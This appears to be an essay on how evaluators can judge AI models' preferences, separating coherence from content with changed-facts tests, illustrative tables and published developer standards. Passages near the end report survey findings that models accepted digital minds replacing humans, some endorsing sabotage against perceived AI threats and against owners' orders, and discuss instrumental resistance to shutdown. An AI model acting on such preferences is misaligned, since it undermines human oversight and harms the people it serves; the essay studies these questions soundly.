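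Other critics argue that Bostrom can't separate intelligence from desire, since finding means to ends already requires wanting something. They seem to misread his thesis, which requires only that planning work equally well for many different desires.

*Arguing orthogonality published form* defends a narrower thesis in three steps. It first argues that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist, including AIXI, a mathematical design for an ideal agent that no real computer could run. It then argues that if people can build AI with human-level intelligence, they can give it any of an extremely broad range of goals. Finally, it extends this claim to any superintelligence that people could build, directly or indirectly.

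These arguments concern what is possible, so they don't predict which ends a trained model will have. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* reports that the preferences of recent models were fairly similar and mostly sensible, such as saving more lives over fewer and human lives over animal ones. For an evaluator, the thesis mainly means that a model's high scores in mathematics are no reason to assume that an objectionable preference must be a mistake.

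### Objecting to an end without calling it irrational

All these philosophers leave an evaluator free to object to a coherent preference for one nationality. A follower of Hume can object on moral grounds while holding that the objection doesn't come from reason alone. Street can object from the standpoint of values most people share. Parfit and Kant also let the evaluator call the preference irrational, but an evaluator who thinks it is unjust can say so without claiming that it is irrational.

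The practical course is therefore to call such an end "objectionable" by a named standard rather than "irrational". Evaluators who disagree about Kant can then agree on the finding. Kantians might complain that this wording favours Hume, but they can still name Kant's principle as the standard and explain why the end fails it.

An unusual end isn't necessarily objectionable. A system that wanted to count sand in its spare time would have a very odd goal, but few people would have grounds to complain unless it kept others from using the beach.

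### Changing the facts

Before judging an end, an evaluator has to check that it is an end and not a preference that depends on some belief. In Hume's example, a person wants a fruit because he thinks it tastes good, and stops wanting it when he learns that it doesn't. If an AI system's preference depends on a belief in this way, changing the belief should change the preference, so the evaluator states the relevant facts in the question, varies them, and checks whether the answers change.

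Suppose a model chooses to save ten people in Nigeria over ten people in the United States 80 per cent of the time. It may value Nigerian lives more, or it may assume that the Americans have a better chance of getting treatment elsewhere. The evaluator asks again, stating that both groups have the same illness, age and life expectancy after treatment, and that neither can get care elsewhere. In another version, the Americans have the greater need.

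The table shows how often three imaginary models would choose the Nigerian group. All three respond equally strongly to a stated difference in need.

| What the question states | Assumes greater need in Nigeria | Values Nigerian lives more | Does both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about need | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Equal need | 50% | 80% | 65% |
| Greater need in the United States | 20% | 50% | 32% |

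The original question can't distinguish the models. When need is equal, the model in the second column has no preference, so its apparent favouritism was a means of helping whoever needed it most. If its assumption about need was wrong, the way to correct it is to give the model better information. The model in the last column keeps part of its preference, which shrinks from 1.39 to 0.62 on the log-odds scale used in the Bradley–Terry model. The assumption about need therefore accounts for a little over half of the original preference.

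A preference could also stay the same because the model ignored the added facts. To check, the evaluator can ask the model to choose between two groups in the same country, one in greater need. If the model picks at random, it isn't using the information, and its answers about the two countries aren't evidence about its ends.

The added sentence can also cause a false alarm in the other direction. Words such as "equal need" may prompt a model to look even-handed, as the revision test can. To check for this, the evaluator can add the same sentence to a choice between saving 10 people and saving 20. If the model's preference for saving 20 also mostly disappears, the model is reacting to the word "equal" and not to the facts about need.

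Some further assumption could always explain a preference, so the evaluator needs a rule for when to stop looking. A reasonable method is to have the model estimate relevant facts about each country in separate conversations, then equalise every fact on which its estimates differ. For GPT-4o, greater need might explain the high value that Mazeika and colleagues found for lives in Nigeria, Pakistan and India. It is a poor explanation for the ten-to-one rate between Japan and the United States, since both are rich. Japanese people live a few years longer on average, but that difference is far too small to explain the rate.

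A preference can survive new facts without being an end. Habits often outlast their reasons, although Hume thought that people stop wanting a means once they learn that it doesn't work. Training could similarly leave a model with a rule of thumb that once earned approval and that the model now applies regardless of the facts. The evaluator can report a preference that survives new facts as "apparently an end", without claiming to know why the model has it.

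### Apparent ends in real experiments

*Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* reports a clear case of a preference that depended on a belief. In controlled experiments, models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a correlated copy of themselves. Cooperating makes sense with anyone who is likely to do the same as you, so the models' apparent tendency to cooperate more with copies doesn't require any special concern for them.

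Cook, Modig and colleagues (2025), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, describe a less clear case. In games where one player divides a sum of money, most of the models they studied favoured equal splits. The researchers fitted a standard formula for inequality aversion. For a player who has at least as much as the other, it is

U = own money − β × (own money − other player's money).

Giving away a dollar costs the player $1 but narrows the gap by $2, so the player should share equally if β, the weight on being ahead, is above ½. Cook and colleagues estimated that the models were more averse to inequality than people typically are in experiments. But when they hid the social context of the game, the models moved towards keeping more for themselves.

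The models' fairness may have been sincere despite this shift, because a model that cares about fairness between people has no reason to share if the question no longer seems to involve another person. Alternatively, the models may have recognised a famous experiment and given the approved answer. An evaluator could tell these explanations apart by keeping the other person in the question and disguising the game, for example as a dispute over who pays for a broken fence.

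Preferences about shutdown need particular care. Bostrom argues that many different goals give an agent reason to keep existing and to prevent changes to its final goals, since it can then do more to achieve them. One would therefore expect a preference for survival even from a system that places no value on survival itself. Mikaelson and colleagues ran a changed-facts test for this by announcing a final round.

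### What futures models prefer

People disagree so deeply about some ends that an evaluator can't rely on a shared reaction. Gundlach (2026), in *What Futures Do AI Models Want?*, surveyed models' views on the long-term future, including decisions about running a leading AI company and spending philanthropic money. The models gave similar answers to many questions. They were relatively comfortable with digital minds replacing biological humans, in some cases even when the change isn't voluntary. They also generally accepted people handing over decisions to AI systems if the gains in welfare were large enough.

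The models accepted AI control only within limits. They generally rejected bargains with rogue AI systems and preferred a world with several centres of power to one that a single AI dominates. Some endorsed AI systems taking extreme measures, including sabotage, to prevent what the models saw as threats from AI. The models differed over how much welfare would justify giving up a human future, and disagreed more sharply over human authority and how to enforce a pause in AI development.

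Gundlach calls the survey exploratory. It took about two weeks, he designed it to cost less than $20 to run, and he hasn't yet tested how robust the answers are. OpenAI's model Astra helped refine the wording of Gundlach's own questions. It would therefore be premature to treat the answers as stable preferences, let alone as ends.

If the answers are stable, the evaluator should present two versions of the scenario, one stating that the digital minds have rich experiences and one stating that they have none. A model may accept digital minds as successors because it assumes that they are conscious and happier than humans. If it accepts the replacement only in the first version, it values welfare, and much of the disagreement with its critics may be about whether digital minds can be conscious. If it also accepts replacement by minds that experience nothing, its goal is much stranger.

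People disagree about these futures too. Torres (2026), in *The Profoundly Dangerous Intersection of AI Welfare and Utilitarian Ethics*, warns that granting AI models moral standing could provide a pretext for neglecting human needs. Torres also quotes Google co-founder Larry Page describing digital life as a desirable next step in cosmic evolution. Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, reports that just over 2,000 Americans were polled and did not find Silicon Valley's visions of an AI utopia desirable. The poll is a good reason for developers not to build such preferences into models that advise the public, but it isn't evidence of an error in reasoning, because a minority can hold an unpopular end consistently.

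### The standards that developers publish

Developers can judge a model's ends against their own documents that describe its intended character. MacAskill and Davidson (2026), in *The importance of AI character*, credit Claude's constitution and OpenAI's model spec with drawing attention to AI character, especially to whether AI systems should be "obedient" or "ethical". This choice affects how to judge Gundlach's findings, because a model that would sabotage a dangerous AI project against its owner's orders fails a standard of obedience, but some ethical standards might permit the sabotage.

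Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) calls for a model that is genuinely helpful, has good values, and avoids unsafe, unethical or deceptive actions. It also states that humanity needs to "avoid irrecoverable mistakes" in the transition to advanced AI. Replacing people against their will would be very hard to undo, so an evaluator could cite this document in objecting to a model that favours doing so.

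DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman argues in *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (2026) that AI systems have no innate preferences or underlying motivations, exist to accomplish goals that humans set, and must remain that way. By this standard, even a harmless wish to count sand would be a defect if it was the model's own.

Published standards don't settle every case. Anthropic tested twelve leading models on scenarios that forced a trade-off between two values from a list of 3,307, and found many differences in behaviour. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* covers 309,815 conversations with three models in 20 languages. Claude expressed more warmth in Hindi and Arabic, and more rigour in English and Russian, so two people who ask about the same business plan in Hindi and Russian may get different impressions of it. Claude's constitution doesn't specify how values should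 vary between languages, and Anthropic isn't sure how much of this variation is desirable.

People can disagree about which standard to use. Pourdavood, in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, points out that specific groups of people write AI constitutions, so the resulting models may reflect particular cultural perspectives. An evaluator should name the standard behind each objection so that readers who reject it can still use the measurements.

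### A report in two parts

The evaluator should report the coherence of a model's preferences separately from their content, because a combined score wouldn't show which one is at fault. A model with a perfectly consistent bias could get the same score as a fair-minded model that sometimes contradicts itself. For both coherence and content, the evaluator should give the method, the verdict, their confidence in it, and the evidence that would change it.

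The table shows how two invented findings might look.

| | Cycle among three job applicants | Ten-to-one rate between Japanese and American lives |
|---|---|---|
| **Coherence** | | |
| Method | 100 fresh answers per pair in each order and wording, a repeat within single conversations, and the revision test | Direct comparisons of 1 Japanese life with 1 to 50 American lives, the loop test with a third country, and the revision test |
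| Verdict | Error of reasoning | No error found |
| Confidence | High that the cycle is an error, low about which answer is wrong | High for the quantities tested |
| What would change it | The model identifies a relevant way in which an applicant differs from one comparison to the next | Larger numbers or other countries produce rates that contradict one another |
| **Content** | | |
| Method | Swap the applicants' names and nationalities, and compare the model's reasons with the employer's hiring policy | Equalise age, illness, years gained and access to treatment, and ask for advice on matched charities |
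| Verdict | No objection under the hiring policy | Apparently an end, and objectionable by the standard that nationality does not affect the worth of a life |
| Confidence | Moderate, because the test covered few nationalities | 77 per cent that it is an end, high that it breaches the standard |
| What would change it | Changing a name changes the recommendation | Stating some further fact removes the preference |

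In the hiring case, suppose the three choices in the cycle won at least 78, 74 and 72 per cent of the time in every condition. These add up to 224 per cent, but a mix of coherent rankings can reach at most 200. The model also agreed that a rival's name is no reason to prefer an applicant, and withdrew the cycle when it saw its answers together. The answer it withdrew varied between conversations, so the report doesn't identify which one was wrong.

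An evaluator can report "no error found" on the exchange rate only if the model doesn't also claim to value all lives equally. If it does, and the evaluator can't tell whether the claim is sincere or only polite, the report should include both the claim and the choices and leave the verdict open.

The figure of 77 per cent combines three judgements. The evaluator might be 95 per cent sure that the preference doesn't come from the wording of the question. If it doesn't, the evaluator might be 90 per cent sure that it doesn't rest on a false belief, and if that is also right, 90 per cent sure that it isn't a means to something else. Multiplying the three gives about 77 per cent. These are personal estimates, but if the evaluator publishes them separately, a reader who trusts the wording less can replace the 95 per cent with 70 and get about 57.

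A later experiment might show that the preference disappears once the question states that both groups have the same number of dependants. The evaluator would then change the content verdict from an objectionable end to an assumption about families, which the developer could check against the facts. The coherence verdict would stay the same.
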